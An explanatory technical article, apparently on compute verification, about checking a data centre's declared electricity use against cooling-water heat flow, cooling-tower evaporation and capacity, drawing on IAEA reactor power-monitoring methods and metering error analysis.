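# Using cooling water and heat rejection to check how much power a computing facility draws

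## Why does a data centre's electricity reappear as heat?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, which must be removed about as fast as it is produced, or the machines overheat. Anyone who doubts a site's stated power use can therefore check it against the warm water and air leaving the site, the water that evaporates to carry heat away, and the cooling equipment, as well as the electricity meter.

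People want to check such figures for different reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their yearly energy use to a European database. In proposals for international agreements on AI, power figures also help to estimate how much computing a site does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one way to estimate the total number of operations, which is to measure the power that the AI chips draw over time, then multiply by the operations they perform per unit of energy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts (MW).

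### The energy balance of a site

Draw a line around the site and count the energy that crosses it. ISO/IEC's *Power usage effectiveness (PUE)* (2025), the final proof of an international standard on data-centre efficiency, does the same, treating a data centre as "a system defined by boundaries through which energy flows". Conservation of energy then gives, over any period:

*electricity in + other energy in = heat out + change in stored energy*

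Any power the site sends back to the grid is subtracted from the first term. When no other energy enters and there is no net change in stored energy, the equation reduces to the rule of thumb in Microsoft's *Modern datacenter heat energy reuse* (2022) that each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity produces one MWh of heat.

"Other energy" mostly means fuel, so the position of the boundary matters. A gas turbine on the site that turns 40% of its fuel into electricity burns 250 MW of gas to deliver 100 MW, and the other 150 MW leaves through the exhaust stack without reaching a server. The European regulation counts the fuel when a cogeneration plant (one that supplies both electricity and useful heat) is inside the boundary. ISO/IEC counts the generator's electrical output and doesn't require the fuel to be measured. One site can therefore honestly report two quite different "total energy" figures.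 For checking a power declaration, the sensible place for the boundary is downstream of the generator, so that only the electricity it delivers counts.

*A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* (2018) mentions absorption chillers, which use heat instead of an electric compressor to provide cooling. If turbine exhaust drives one of these chillers, the site rejects that heat along with the servers' heat, and a checker who overlooked it would mistake it for undeclared electricity use.

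### Why computing keeps almost nothing

A processor computes by moving electric charge on and off tiny wires and switches, and their resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. The processor keeps none of this energy because it doesn't lift weights or make chemicals, which could store some of it.

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and even that energy leaves as heat. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) gives the limit as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. The table in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy to switch a logic gate once in a real chip at between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the limit.

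Stored data holds a very small amount of energy. The same table gives 10⁻¹⁴ joules for storing a bit in working memory, so filling a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 80 joules, which a 100 MW site uses in under a microsecond. Data Center Dynamics' *Combining heat and compute* quotes a claim that generating data accounts for less than 0.1% of the conversion, which is true, but the actual share is far smaller.

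Some energy leaves the building as signals. Bellman (2019), in *Energy Efficiency*, a post to a mailing list of network operators, estimated that at least 99% of the energy becomes heat inside the building and the rest escapes as light and electricity in network cables and as noise. Kuhnke (2019), replying in the same thread, called the share that leaves through fibre infinitesimal. These are engineers' estimates, not measurements, but a rough calculation supports them. Ten thousand outgoing fibres carrying a generous tenth of a watt each would take away one kilowatt, a hundred-thousandth of what a 100 MW site consumes.

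Storage is the exception that can substantially distort a reading, but only temporarily. A charging battery draws electricity that yields no heat until the battery discharges. A tank of chilled water has the opposite effect. While chillers cool the tank at night, the site rejects more heat than its electricity use explains, and when the tank absorbs the servers' heat the next afternoon, the site rejects less. *Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers* (2025) cites studies of such storage at reservoir scale. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1°C takes 1.163 kWh, so a 10,000 cubic metre tank with a 10°C swing holds about 116 MWh, a little over an hour of a 100 MW site's heat. That could hide the site's entire power draw for one hour, but over a 30-day month, in which the site consumes 72,000 MWh, the difference between a full tank and an empty one is 0.16% of consumption.

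The building also stores heat, but more briefly. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) represents a site as a network of heat stores and resistances, with separate air and liquid paths and controls that act only when a temperature leaves its permitted band. In such a system, the heat leaving in a given minute may not match the heat produced in that minute, so it is better to compare averages over hours or days.

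### From the chip to the open air

In older or less dense halls, fans blow cool air through the servers. The warmed air then transfers its heat to chilled water, which carries it to the cooling plant. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for managing computing work across several data centres, models each of these steps.

AI hardware now produces too much heat for air cooling alone. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the draw of one Nvidia rack of 72 chips at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a common rack elsewhere. At that density, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, then passes its heat to a water loop that serves the building. Some airflow still cools the power supplies, memory and storage, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026). A liquid-cooled hall therefore gives off heat through both liquid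 and air, and metering only the liquid would undercount it.

What happens next is a separate matter from what happens at the chip. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, make the point that "liquid cooled" describes how heat leaves the servers and tells nobody how it leaves the site. The building's water may go through a chiller, which moves heat from cool water to warmer water or air and adds the heat of its own compressor. Or it may skip the chiller, if the weather is cool enough or the servers tolerate warm enough water. After that the heat goes outdoors in one of a few ways:

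- through a cooling tower, which evaporates part of the water into moving air;
- through a dry cooler, a fan-blown radiator that evaporates nothing;
- through the outdoor coils of an air-cooled chiller, also dry;
- into a river, which Epoch AI notes can harm aquatic life and which US law restricts;
- to a heat customer, such as a district heating network.

*Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, finds that a typical site combines several cooling methods depending on climate and available water, so heat may leave by different routes in winter and summer.

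The newest sites may not need chillers for at least part of the year. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With water entering the racks at 33 °C, evaporative systems could do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone. Dry systems needed water at 49 °C to do the same. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up to 45 °C, and in the simulation that temperature would let dry-cooled sites do without chillers on about 77% of the world's land. These are model results for well-designed systems, and many existing sites use colder water. Removing chillers mostly makes a power check easier, because there is one less large load to account for between the servers and the outdoor air.

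### IT power, facility power and PUE

Facility power is all the electricity a site consumes, including cooling, lighting and conversion losses. IT power is the part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility energy divided by IT energy over the same period, which ISO/IEC sets at twelve months. At a PUE of 1.25, the site uses another 0.25 kWh on everything else for every kilowatt-hour the IT equipment uses.

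The split below is an invented example, in round numbers, for a site that draws 100 MW, has a PUE of 1.25, and uses electric chillers and cooling towers.

| Where the electricity goes | MW | Where its heat goes |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, storage, network | 80 | Cooling loop |
| Battery back-up units and indoor wiring | 2 | Cooling loop, through the room air |
| Lighting, offices, security | 1 | Cooling loop, through the room air |
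| Pumps | 2 | Cooling loop |
| Chiller compressors | 11 | Cooling loop, on the tower side of the chiller |
| Tower fans | 2 | Straight to the outdoor air |
| Outdoor transformers and switchgear | 2 | Straight to the outdoor air |

Three accurate meters on this site would give three different readings. The electricity meter would read 100 MW. A heat meter between the chillers and the cooling towers would read 96 MW, because the fans and transformers release their heat outside the water loop. A heat meter on the indoor side of the chillers would read 85 MW, because it also excludes the heat added by the compressors. A checker who ignored the meter's position could report a 15 MW shortfall at a site that had declared its power draw accurately.

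The proportions of the overhead vary, but their order of size is fairly certain. *High-level environmental sustainability guidelines for large accelerator facilities* (2025), written for physics laboratories that run their own computing, identifies cooling as the most important overhead and describes losses in transformers and cables as much smaller. Most of the overhead is therefore either heat that enters the cooling loop or power used by equipment whose size a checker can look up.

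Getting from facility power to IT power is harder, because heat from computing can't be told apart from heat from cooling and other overhead. 100 MW of heat could come from 93 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.08 or from 71 MW at 1.4. Both values are realistic. Zhang and colleagues' models reach 1.07 to 1.08 for current liquid-cooled designs that never need a chiller, and *Methodology*, the notes behind Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, assumes 1.4 for operators other than the largest cloud companies. That 1.4 is a *peak* PUE, which compares power capacity instead of energy use over a year and tends to be a little higher because hot days demand more cooling. According to Epoch AI, servers at peak need 1.53 times the power of their AI chips, and all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the chips therefore account for about 41% of the facility's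 total power.

A declared PUE also depends on where the operator meters IT energy. ISO/IEC allows metering at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (the battery back-up), further along at the distribution boards, or at the equipment itself, and the European regulation normally requires the first. Metering there counts some wiring losses as computing. If half of the 2 MW in the table's second row arose after that point, the same site would report 81 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.23. For sites that buy chilled water from a district network, the ISO/IEC standard adds the electricity the supplier used to produce the cooling to the site's total, at 0.4 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of cooling if the actual figure is unknown. That electricity never entered the site, and its heat appears at the supplier's plant.

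### Measuring use and measuring capacity

A checker can use three physical quantities in place of an electricity meter reading. The most direct is heat flow, which the checker can calculate from the cooling water's flow rate and temperature change. The next, at sites with cooling towers, is the amount of water evaporated, since each litre carries away a known amount of heat. The third is cooling capacity, the most heat that the installed equipment can remove under stated conditions.

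Heat flow and evaporated water measure how much power a site used, while cooling capacity shows only the most it could use. The gap is large in ordinary operation. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the AI data centres it covers at 60 to 80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, and designers also add spare cooling units in case one fails. A cooling plant big enough for 100 MW is therefore consistent with a declared average of 65 MW, but not with one of 130 MW, because a site can't keep producing more heat than it can get rid of.

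### Excess heat and missing heat

A checker who has a declared electricity figure and a measured heat figure can find them apart in either direction.

If more heat leaves a site than its declared electricity explains, that suggests an undeclared power supply. Suppose an operator declares 100 MW from the grid while on-site gas turbines feed another 40 MW to the servers. The grid meter is accurate, but the declaration is false, and the cooling plant has to remove roughly 140 MW because the servers produce the same heat whatever the power source. On-site generation is common enough to make this a practical concern. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned to start on its own gas turbines before connecting to the grid, and that xAI may have deployed turbines before it had permits for them, though neither is a case of a false power figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International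 Agreements About AI Development* argues that covert generation of substantial power may be possible, because some military reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity aboard aircraft carriers.

If less heat leaves than the declared electricity should produce, some of the power may be going elsewhere. For example, the meter at the fence might record 100 MW, and the operator might declare that the halls inside use all of it, while the heat leaving those halls accounts for only 70 MW. The other 30 MW could be running through a buried cable to an undeclared second building, warming a neighbour's greenhouses, or charging a battery during the hour of the reading. Measuring for longer easily rules out the battery, but ruling out the greenhouses requires a heat meter on the pipe that supplies them.

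## How is power calculated from water flow and temperature?

Cooling water warms up as it takes heat out of a building. To calculate how much heat it removes, a checker needs to know how much water flows past each second, how much warmer it is on the way out, and its specific heat, which is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius. For water, this is about 4.19 kilojoules.

*heat flow = mass flow × specific heat × temperature difference*

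Temperature differences are usually given in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius. Suppose a site gives off 100 MW, or 100,000 kilojoules a second, into water that warms by 10 K. Each kilogram carries off about 42 kilojoules, so the site needs about 2,390 kg of water a second. To check a site's power, a checker multiplies the measured flow by the measured temperature difference and water's specific heat, which gives the rate of heat output. Adding up this heat over a month gives the energy, which the checker can compare with the electricity bill.

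Most flow meters measure volume, so the checker has to convert litres to kilograms using the density at the flow meter's temperature. Water at 45 °C is about 0.8% less dense than water at 20 °C. Many operators also add glycol, an antifreeze, which has a larger effect. A half-and-half mix of water and ethylene glycol carries roughly 15% less heat per litre than pure water, so a checker who assumed pure water would overstate the site's heat by roughly 18%. Testing a sample from the loop shows how much glycol it contains.

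### What a small temperature error costs

The calculation uses the difference between two thermometer readings, so a small error in either one can cause a large error in the result. An error of 0.1 K in that difference changes the calculated heat by 1% when the water warms by 10 K, and by 2.5% when it warms by 4 K. The flow meter adds its own error. When the two errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square each percentage, add the squares and take the square root.

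| Water warms by | Error from 0.1 K in the sensor pair | Combined with a 1% flow error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 K | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 K | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 4 K | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 K | 5.0% | 5.1% |

An operator could deliberately make the reading less precise by pumping more water, which shrinks the temperature difference, but the pumps would use much more power. In a fixed set of pipes, pump power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so reducing the difference from 10 K to 4 K takes 2.5 times the flow and about 16 times the pump power. Pumps that normally use 2 MW would need about 30 MW.

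An error that both thermometers share cancels out. If each reads 0.3 K too high, the difference is still right, which is why makers of heat meters sell thermometers in matched pairs. A fixed offset between the two does make the result wrong, and a longer measurement doesn't remove it, because averaging only reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next. The best way to correct for the offset is to circulate water while the servers are off. Both thermometers should then read nearly the same, and any difference not due to heat from the pumps is the offset. An International Atomic Energy Agency guide for research reactors describes a similar method, in which operators compare sensors using data already in the plant's computer, find those that have drifted, and recalibrate only those.

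### Where the meters go

A flow meter works best on a long straight run of pipe, because bends and valves disturb the flow and distort the reading. The thermometers belong on the main supply and return pipes, far enough downstream of any junction that the water has mixed.

The flow meter and the thermometers must also measure the same water. Many cooling loops have a bypass, a pipe that lets some cold water return without passing through the building. If a fifth of the 2,390 kg/s from before goes through the bypass, the other 1,910 kg/s warms by 12.5 K in the building, then mixes with the bypass water, so the combined return is only 10 K warmer than the supply. A checker can use the full flow with 10 K, or the building's flow with 12.5 K, and get 100 MW either way. But if the flow meter is on the building's branch and the thermometers are on the mixed pipes, the result is 80 MW, which is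 20 MW too low even though every instrument is accurate.

At an ordinary water speed of 2 metres a second, 2,390 kg/s would need a pipe about 1.2 metres across. Large sites therefore tend to split the flow among several loops, each with its own meters. If the loops' measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel, so ten equal loops with a 2% error each give a total with an error of about 0.6%. Errors from a calibration fault shared by all ten loops would not cancel this way.

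### The chiller balance

At a site with chillers, a meter on the tower side reads higher than one on the building side, by the compressors' heat:

*heat to the tower = heat from the building + compressor power*

A chiller's coefficient of performance is the heat it removes from the building divided by the electricity its compressor uses. A chiller with a coefficient of 6 that removes 100 MW uses 16.7 MW, so the cooling tower must reject 116.7 MW. If the checker meters only the building side and knows only that the coefficient is between 5 and 7, the heat to the tower could be anywhere from 114.3 to 120 MW, an uncertainty of about 2.5% either way. In cool weather, when the water can bypass the chillers, the compressors use no electricity, so the checker can't apply one coefficient to the whole year.

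Metering all three quantities is more useful because any two of them predict the third. Suppose the building-side meter shows 100 MW and the compressors draw 16.7 MW. The tower-side meter should then show 116.7 MW. If it shows 130 MW, either an instrument is wrong or another 13.3 MW is entering the loop between the meters, perhaps from a second hall that the operator connected to the same towers and didn't declare. To hide that hall, the operator would have to falsify readings so that all three still agreed.

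If the budget covers only one meter, it should go on the tower side. The checker can then use equipment ratings to add the share of power that goes to the tower fans and outdoor transformers.

### How nuclear inspectors use the same method

The IAEA, which checks that states aren't using civil nuclear sites to make weapons, measures the heat from some research reactors this way. Research reactors are mostly small and produce neutrons for science and medical isotopes instead of electricity. They also make plutonium as a by-product, and inspectors can estimate how much from the heat output. By a common rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At 25 MW, it would take most of a year to make 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

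The IAEA's advanced thermohydraulic power monitor tracks temperature and water flow in a reactor's primary cooling loop (the one that passes through the core), then calculates the rate of energy flow and the total energy, according to the agency's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. Inspectors compare the result with the power that the operator declared. The handbook gives another reason for using heat, which is that the heat balance still holds when operators of research reactors rearrange the core, as they often do, even though this changes the radiation around it. The heat balance would also hold at a data centre that replaced its servers, and an inspector wouldn't need to see the servers.

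Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, report that the monitor is the most common of the extra measures the IAEA requires at reactors of 25 MW or more. The agency owns the sensors, which Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, describe as thermocouples (electrical thermometers) and acoustic flow meters, which time or track sound passing through the water. Inspectors seal the monitor's cabinet so they can tell whether anyone has opened it.

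Neither the handbook's entry on the monitor nor the IAEA's 2019 article *Verifying the Research* gives a figure for the monitor's accuracy. According to the article, inspectors can read the monitor remotely, and when they know how much plutonium a reactor has made, they can adjust how often they visit, which saves time for them and for the operator. Curtis and colleagues add that running fuel for unusually short periods, which produces plutonium better suited to weapons, changes the normal cooling pattern, so the monitor can expose an operator who does this.

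It also covers the time between visits. The IAEA's standard agreements give states at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and Curtis and colleagues worry that an operator could use the delay to stop or disguise undeclared work. A data centre can cut its power draw far faster than a reactor operator can hide fuel, so a single reading on the day of a visit would be weak evidence of how much power the facility drew during the rest of the month.

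The monitor's record is modest. Reid and colleagues write that such measurements have had "some success" at a limited number of high-power reactors, and that more investment could make them more capable and practical. Most research reactors are well below the threshold. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, in *Safeguards at research reactors*, put the vast majority at 10 MW or less. Many of the small ones have no pumped cooling loop because the pool water circulates by itself as it warms, so the monitor has no pipe to attach to. A data hall whose fans blow the heat straight outdoors poses the same problem.

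### How accurate have reactor measurements been?

Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Thermal Power in the 3 MW TRIGA MARK II*, calculated the power of a research reactor in Bangladesh whose core sits in a pool of water. They ran it for 20 minutes each at nominal powers of 1, 1.5 and 2 MW, and measured the flow and the temperatures on both sides of the heat exchanger where the reactor's water warms a second loop. The calculated heat was 831.5, 1,293.5 and 1,755.4 kW, which is 17%, 14% and 12% below the nominal powers. They attribute the shortfall mainly to the analogue instruments, and also to fluctuations in the flow and measurement uncertainty.

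The published readings support that, but they also suggest other causes. The reactor's water cooled by only 1.8 to 2.6 K in the heat exchanger. At 1.8 K, an error of 0.1 K between the two sensors changes the calculated heat by more than 5%, and an offset of just under 0.4 K would explain the entire shortfall at both 1 and 1.5 MW. The flow also looks doubtful, since the heat and temperature figures imply about 110 kg/s through the reactor's side of the exchanger in the first run and about 145 kg/s in the last.

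The heat measurements on the two sides of the exchanger don't match either. At 1 MW, the second loop appeared to gain 13% less heat than the reactor's water lost. At 2 MW it appeared to gain 6% more, which is impossible unless some heat came from elsewhere. The total for the 2 MW run is also uncertain. The paper reaches 1,755.4 kW by adding 185 kW for losses outside the exchanger, but a separate calculation of the heat escaping from the pipes and a holding tank gives only 13 kW. Using that figure would make the total 1,583.5 kW, 21% below nominal.

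The pool also stores heat as it warms. An earlier test on the same reactor found that warming the pool by one degree takes about 27 kWh. If the heat missing from the 1.5 MW run had stayed in the pool for 20 minutes, the water would have warmed by 2.6 °C. Temperatures at the tank were about 3 °C higher after that run than after the 1 MW run. If the runs followed closely on one another, storage alone could account for most of the gap, and a longer run would have removed it. The 12 to 17% discrepancy therefore shows how wrong a short test with small temperature differences and old instruments can be, rather than how wrong the method is in general.

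At 100 kW, the same team also tried shutting off the cooling, stirring the pool and timing how fast it warmed, which gave 98 kW. A working data centre can't switch off its cooling for an hour, but it can use a related method from reactors, calibration with heaters of known power. Al Anid (2025), in *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR*, lowered electric heaters into the pool of a small Canadian reactor and recorded how the water warmed at five settings from 1.5 to 9 kW. By this calibration, the reactor was producing 10 to 20% more heat than the control room showed. A separate heat balance, with an uncertainty of 2 to 10%, also gave a higher result, so the control-room figure appears to have been too low.

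Data-centre builders already own load banks, large electric heaters that they usually use to test the cooling system before the servers arrive. An inspector present at these tests could compare the heat meters' readings with the known electrical input and correct the meters before anyone had a reason to dispute the result.

*Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017), slides about the research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes another safeguard. The operators measure coolant temperature with both thermocouples and resistance thermometers, and use both analogue and digital transmitters. A fault common to one type is unlikely to affect the other in the same way, so their readings drift apart and the operators notice.

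### The best meters, and why their accuracy doesn't transfer

Operators of nuclear power stations have a strong financial reason to measure heat accurately, because their licences limit how much heat a reactor may produce. They calculate a reactor's power from the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. The traditional meter is a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe where the drop in pressure indicates the flow. Deposits build up in the narrow part and make the meter read too high, so operators unknowingly run the plant below its limit.

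US rules long required safety analyses to assume that a reactor was running 2% above its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring that power. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began letting operators assume a smaller margin if they could show that their instruments justified it, and use the difference to produce more power. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Westinghouse and a partner asked the NRC in 1999 to accept their ultrasonic meter, Crossflow, in support of 1% power increases. In tests at several laboratories, its readings matched the laboratories' own to within the laboratories' measurement uncertainty. But the NRC later suspended its approval of Crossflow for this purpose, after plants using it had run slightly above their licensed power.

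Other ultrasonic meters have done better. Sensia's *Ultrasonic Flow Meters* calls the company's own product the most accurate for feedwater. That is the manufacturer's claim, but the NRC has approved power increases of up to about 1.7% for plants that use this kind of meter, which leaves only about 0.3% for error in the reactor's total power.

A data centre is unlikely to match this accuracy, even with the same flow meter, because errors in temperature matter more. A kilogram of feedwater takes up roughly 1,800 kilojoules as it turns into steam, so an error of 0.1 K in its temperature has little effect. A kilogram of cooling water that warms by 10 K takes up only 42 kilojoules. Sensia's *CALDON LEFM 2010RCT System* describes an ultrasonic thermometer for reactor coolant that measures the temperature difference to within 0.55 K. This is adequate in a reactor whose coolant warms by 30 K or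 more, but it would mean an error of 5.5% in cooling water that warms by 10 K and 14% in water that warms by 4 K.

### What commercial heat meters promise

A heat meter combines a flow sensor, a matched pair of thermometers and a calculator that computes heat from their readings. District heating companies use heat meters to bill customers, so the law limits their error. The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive has three accuracy classes, with class 1 the strictest. The classes differ only in how much error they allow in the flow sensor. The limits for the thermometers and the calculator are the same in all three, and they allow more error as the temperature difference shrinks.

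The table adds up the three allowances for a meter running at its rated flow and built for differences as small as 3 K.

| Accuracy class | Maximum error at 10 K | Maximum error at 4 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 7.1% |

These are legal maximums, which assume that every part of the meter is wrong by its full allowance in the same direction. A well-kept meter normally does better, but an operator could still cite these figures in a dispute. If a class 2 meter reads 96 MW at a site that should be putting 100 MW into its cooling water, the gap is within the legal limit, so the checker cannot challenge the operator on that reading alone. Calibrating the individual meter, preferably at the flows and temperatures the site uses, would justify a smaller margin of error.

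### What the checker needs from the operator

An inspector needs access to the pipes but doesn't always need to cut into them. Kanda, Sharp and colleagues measured the total coolant flow at a unit of the Bruce A nuclear plant in Canada with an ultrasonic meter clamped to the outside of the pipe. An inspector could bring a similar meter to a data centre and install it while the site is running.

A clamp-on meter measures the speed of the water, which the checker multiplies by the pipe's internal cross-sectional area to get the flow. If the operator's drawings show an internal diameter of 600 millimetres, but 3 millimetres of mineral scale have built up on the wall, the true diameter is 1% smaller and the calculated flow is 2% too high. A drawing that gives the wrong wall thickness causes the same kind of error. An ultrasonic thickness gauge can check the metal, but scale is harder to detect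 from outside.

The thermometers are the easiest part to tamper with. If the supply and return water differ by 10 K, someone could hide a tenth of the site's heat by warming the supply-side sensor by 1 K, without opening the electronics cabinet. Seals therefore have to protect the sensors and their cables as well. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers the same route with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. For a cooling loop, the equivalent might be a second pair of thermometers of a different kind, placed where the operator can't easily reach them.

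The operator's declared power figure needs protection as well as the instruments. An operator who can revise the figure after seeing the heat reading can always make the two match. Reid and colleagues recommend that reactor operators send the IAEA frequent reports through a secure electronic mailbox, as uranium enrichment plants already do, so that operators cannot rewrite their records later. A data centre could file its hourly power figures the same way, before anyone compares them with the heat readings.

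Finally, the meters must cover every loop that carries heat away, including any pipe to a heat customer. Complete coverage is harder to confirm than a meter's accuracy because a missing loop produces no suspicious reading. The IAEA asks states for design information about each reactor, visits to confirm it, and expects an update when an operator increases the plant's capacity to remove heat. A data-centre inspector would similarly need the piping drawings and the right to walk along the pipes to check them. Even then, the meters would not register heat from a hall with its own rooftop dry coolers and no connection to the main loop.

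## How much does evaporated water say about power?

A checker who knows how much water a cooling tower evaporated can estimate the heat it removed without installing a flow meter and thermometers on the cooling loop. The pipe that supplies the tower is also much smaller than the loop's pipes. A tower removing 100 MW takes in roughly 44 litres of new water a second, compared with about 2,390 in the earlier example's loop.

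Nobody meters the vapour, so the checker has to calculate the evaporation from the water entering the tower, and then the heat from the evaporation. Each step depends on a quantity that can change while the site's power stays the same.

### The water balance of a tower

Hot water from the building falls through the tower while fans draw air past it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water returns to the building. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the balance in EPA's *WaterSense at Work* (2012):

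*makeup = evaporation + drift + blowdown + leaks and overflows*

Makeup is the water the operator adds. Drift is droplets that moving air carries off. Blowdown is water the operator drains on purpose, because evaporation leaves behind dissolved minerals that would eventually coat the equipment in scale.

Those minerals help the checker. Apart from what treatment chemicals add, they enter the tower only in the makeup, and they leave only in liquid water, since vapour carries none. Let C, the cycles of concentration, be the number of times more concentrated the minerals are in the tower water than in the makeup. If C is 4, each litre that leaves as liquid takes away the minerals from four litres of makeup, so the liquid losses must be a quarter of the makeup. The other three quarters evaporated. In general:

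*makeup = evaporation × C/(C − 1)*

Deriving this formula doesn't strictly require neglecting drift, though people often do. Droplets contain the same minerals as blowdown, so a C measured in the tower water already reflects drift and any leak from the tower's basin. Drift is also small. Zhang and colleagues assume it is 0.01% of the circulating water, and Engineered Systems' *Weather Report* (2003), an article in a US trade magazine for building engineers, assumes 0.1%. For the 100 MW tower, these come to about 21 and 206 cubic metres a day, compared with evaporation of nearly 3,000.

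The table gives the makeup for a tower that evaporates 2,840 cubic metres a day.

| Cycles of concentration | Makeup per litre evaporated | Makeup per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 litres | 5,690 m³ |
| 3 | 1.50 litres | 4,270 m³ |
| 4 | 1.33 litres | 3,790 m³ |
| 5 | 1.25 litres | 3,560 m³ |
| 9 | 1.13 litres | 3,200 m³ |

Operators choose where in this range to run. The US Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* notes that many systems operate at two to four cycles, and Zhang and colleagues assume nine. *Water Usage in Data Centers* (2025), by the US electricity research institute EPRI, gives Google's published totals for 2023 as 7.7 billion gallons withdrawn and 1.6 billion discharged. If all of that water had gone through cooling towers, the average would be about 4.8 cycles.

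Makeup depends little on the exact value of C when C is high. A 10% error in C changes the calculated evaporation by about 10% when C is 2, 3% when it is 4, and only 1% when it is 9. Sites that conserve water run at high C, so they are easier to check.

### How much heat a litre carries away

Evaporating a kilogram of water at 30 °C takes about 2.43 megajoules (MJ), according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues use. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so if all the heat left by evaporation, the tower would evaporate about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour. Usually some of the heat warms the air directly instead. The latent share is the fraction that evaporation carries off:

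*litres evaporated = kilowatt-hours of heat × 1.48 × latent share*

The latent share depends on the weather. Cold air takes up a lot of heat simply by getting warmer and can't hold much vapour, so less water evaporates. Warm, dry air takes up less heat by warming, so more water evaporates. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, stresses that the same cooling load can produce quite different amounts of evaporation. Its rule of thumb for typical design conditions is that about 1% of the circulating water evaporates for each 12.5 °F (6.9 K) that the tower cools it, which works out to a latent share of about 0.84. ASHRAE adds that the seasonal average is lower, because designers size towers for hot weather.

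An engineer can calculate the share for any hour. The temperature and humidity of the outdoor air determine its energy and moisture content as it enters the tower. Dividing the tower's heat by the airflow gives the energy each kilogram of air gains. Air normally leaves a tower saturated, holding as much vapour as it can, so its energy content on leaving also determines its moisture content. The difference in moisture content between the entering and leaving air is the evaporation per kilogram of air.

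The next table applies this method to a tower at sea level whose air gains 45 kilojoules per kilogram.

| Outdoor air | Latent share | Evaporated per kWh of heat | Evaporated per day at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C, 80% humidity | 0.57 | 0.83 litres | 1,990 m³ |
| 15 °C, 60% humidity | 0.74 | 1.10 litres | 2,630 m³ |
| 32 °C, 70% humidity | 0.87 | 1.29 litres | 3,100 m³ |
| 38 °C, 15% humidity | 1.12 | 1.67 litres | 4,000 m³ |

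The desert day in the last row has a latent share above 1. The 38 °C air entering the tower is hotter than the air leaving it, so it gives up some heat to the water, and evaporation has to remove that heat as well as the site's. Therefore 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour is a good upper limit in most climates but not a strict one, as both ASHRAE and Zhang and colleagues point out.

Fan speed also affects evaporation. Doubling the airflow on the 15 °C day raises the latent share from 0.74 to about 0.80, because the air leaves cooler and takes up less of the heat by warming. On the freezing day, the same change lowers evaporation by about 8%. A weather record alone therefore leaves several per cent of uncertainty. The operator's fan logs or a thermometer in the air leaving the tower could reduce it.

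### From 100 MW to cubic metres, and back again

A tower that removes 100 MW for a full day rejects 2,400 MWh of heat, or 8.64 million MJ. With a latent share of 0.8, evaporation carries off 6.91 million MJ, which takes about 2,840 cubic metres of water at 2.43 MJ per kilogram. At four cycles of concentration, makeup is 4/3 of evaporation, or 3,790 cubic metres, of which the operator drains about 950 as blowdown.

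A checker starts from the other end:

*heat = makeup × (1 − 1/C) × latent heat ÷ latent share*

With 3,790 cubic metres of makeup water, four cycles of concentration and a latent share of 0.8, this gives 100 MW again. If the makeup meter instead shows 4,170 cubic metres, 10% more, the site might be rejecting an extra 10 MW. But the cycles of concentration might have fallen from 4 to about 3.1, because a valve stuck open or the operator became less careful about water treatment. Or warmer weather might have raised the latent share from 0.80 to 0.88.

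| Explanation for 4,170 m³ of makeup | Evaporation | Blowdown | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat rose to 110 MW | 3,130 m³ | 1,040 m³ | 4.0 |
| Cycles slipped | 2,840 m³ | 1,330 m³ | 3.1 |
| Latent share rose to 0.88 | 3,130 m³ | 1,040 m³ | 4.0 |

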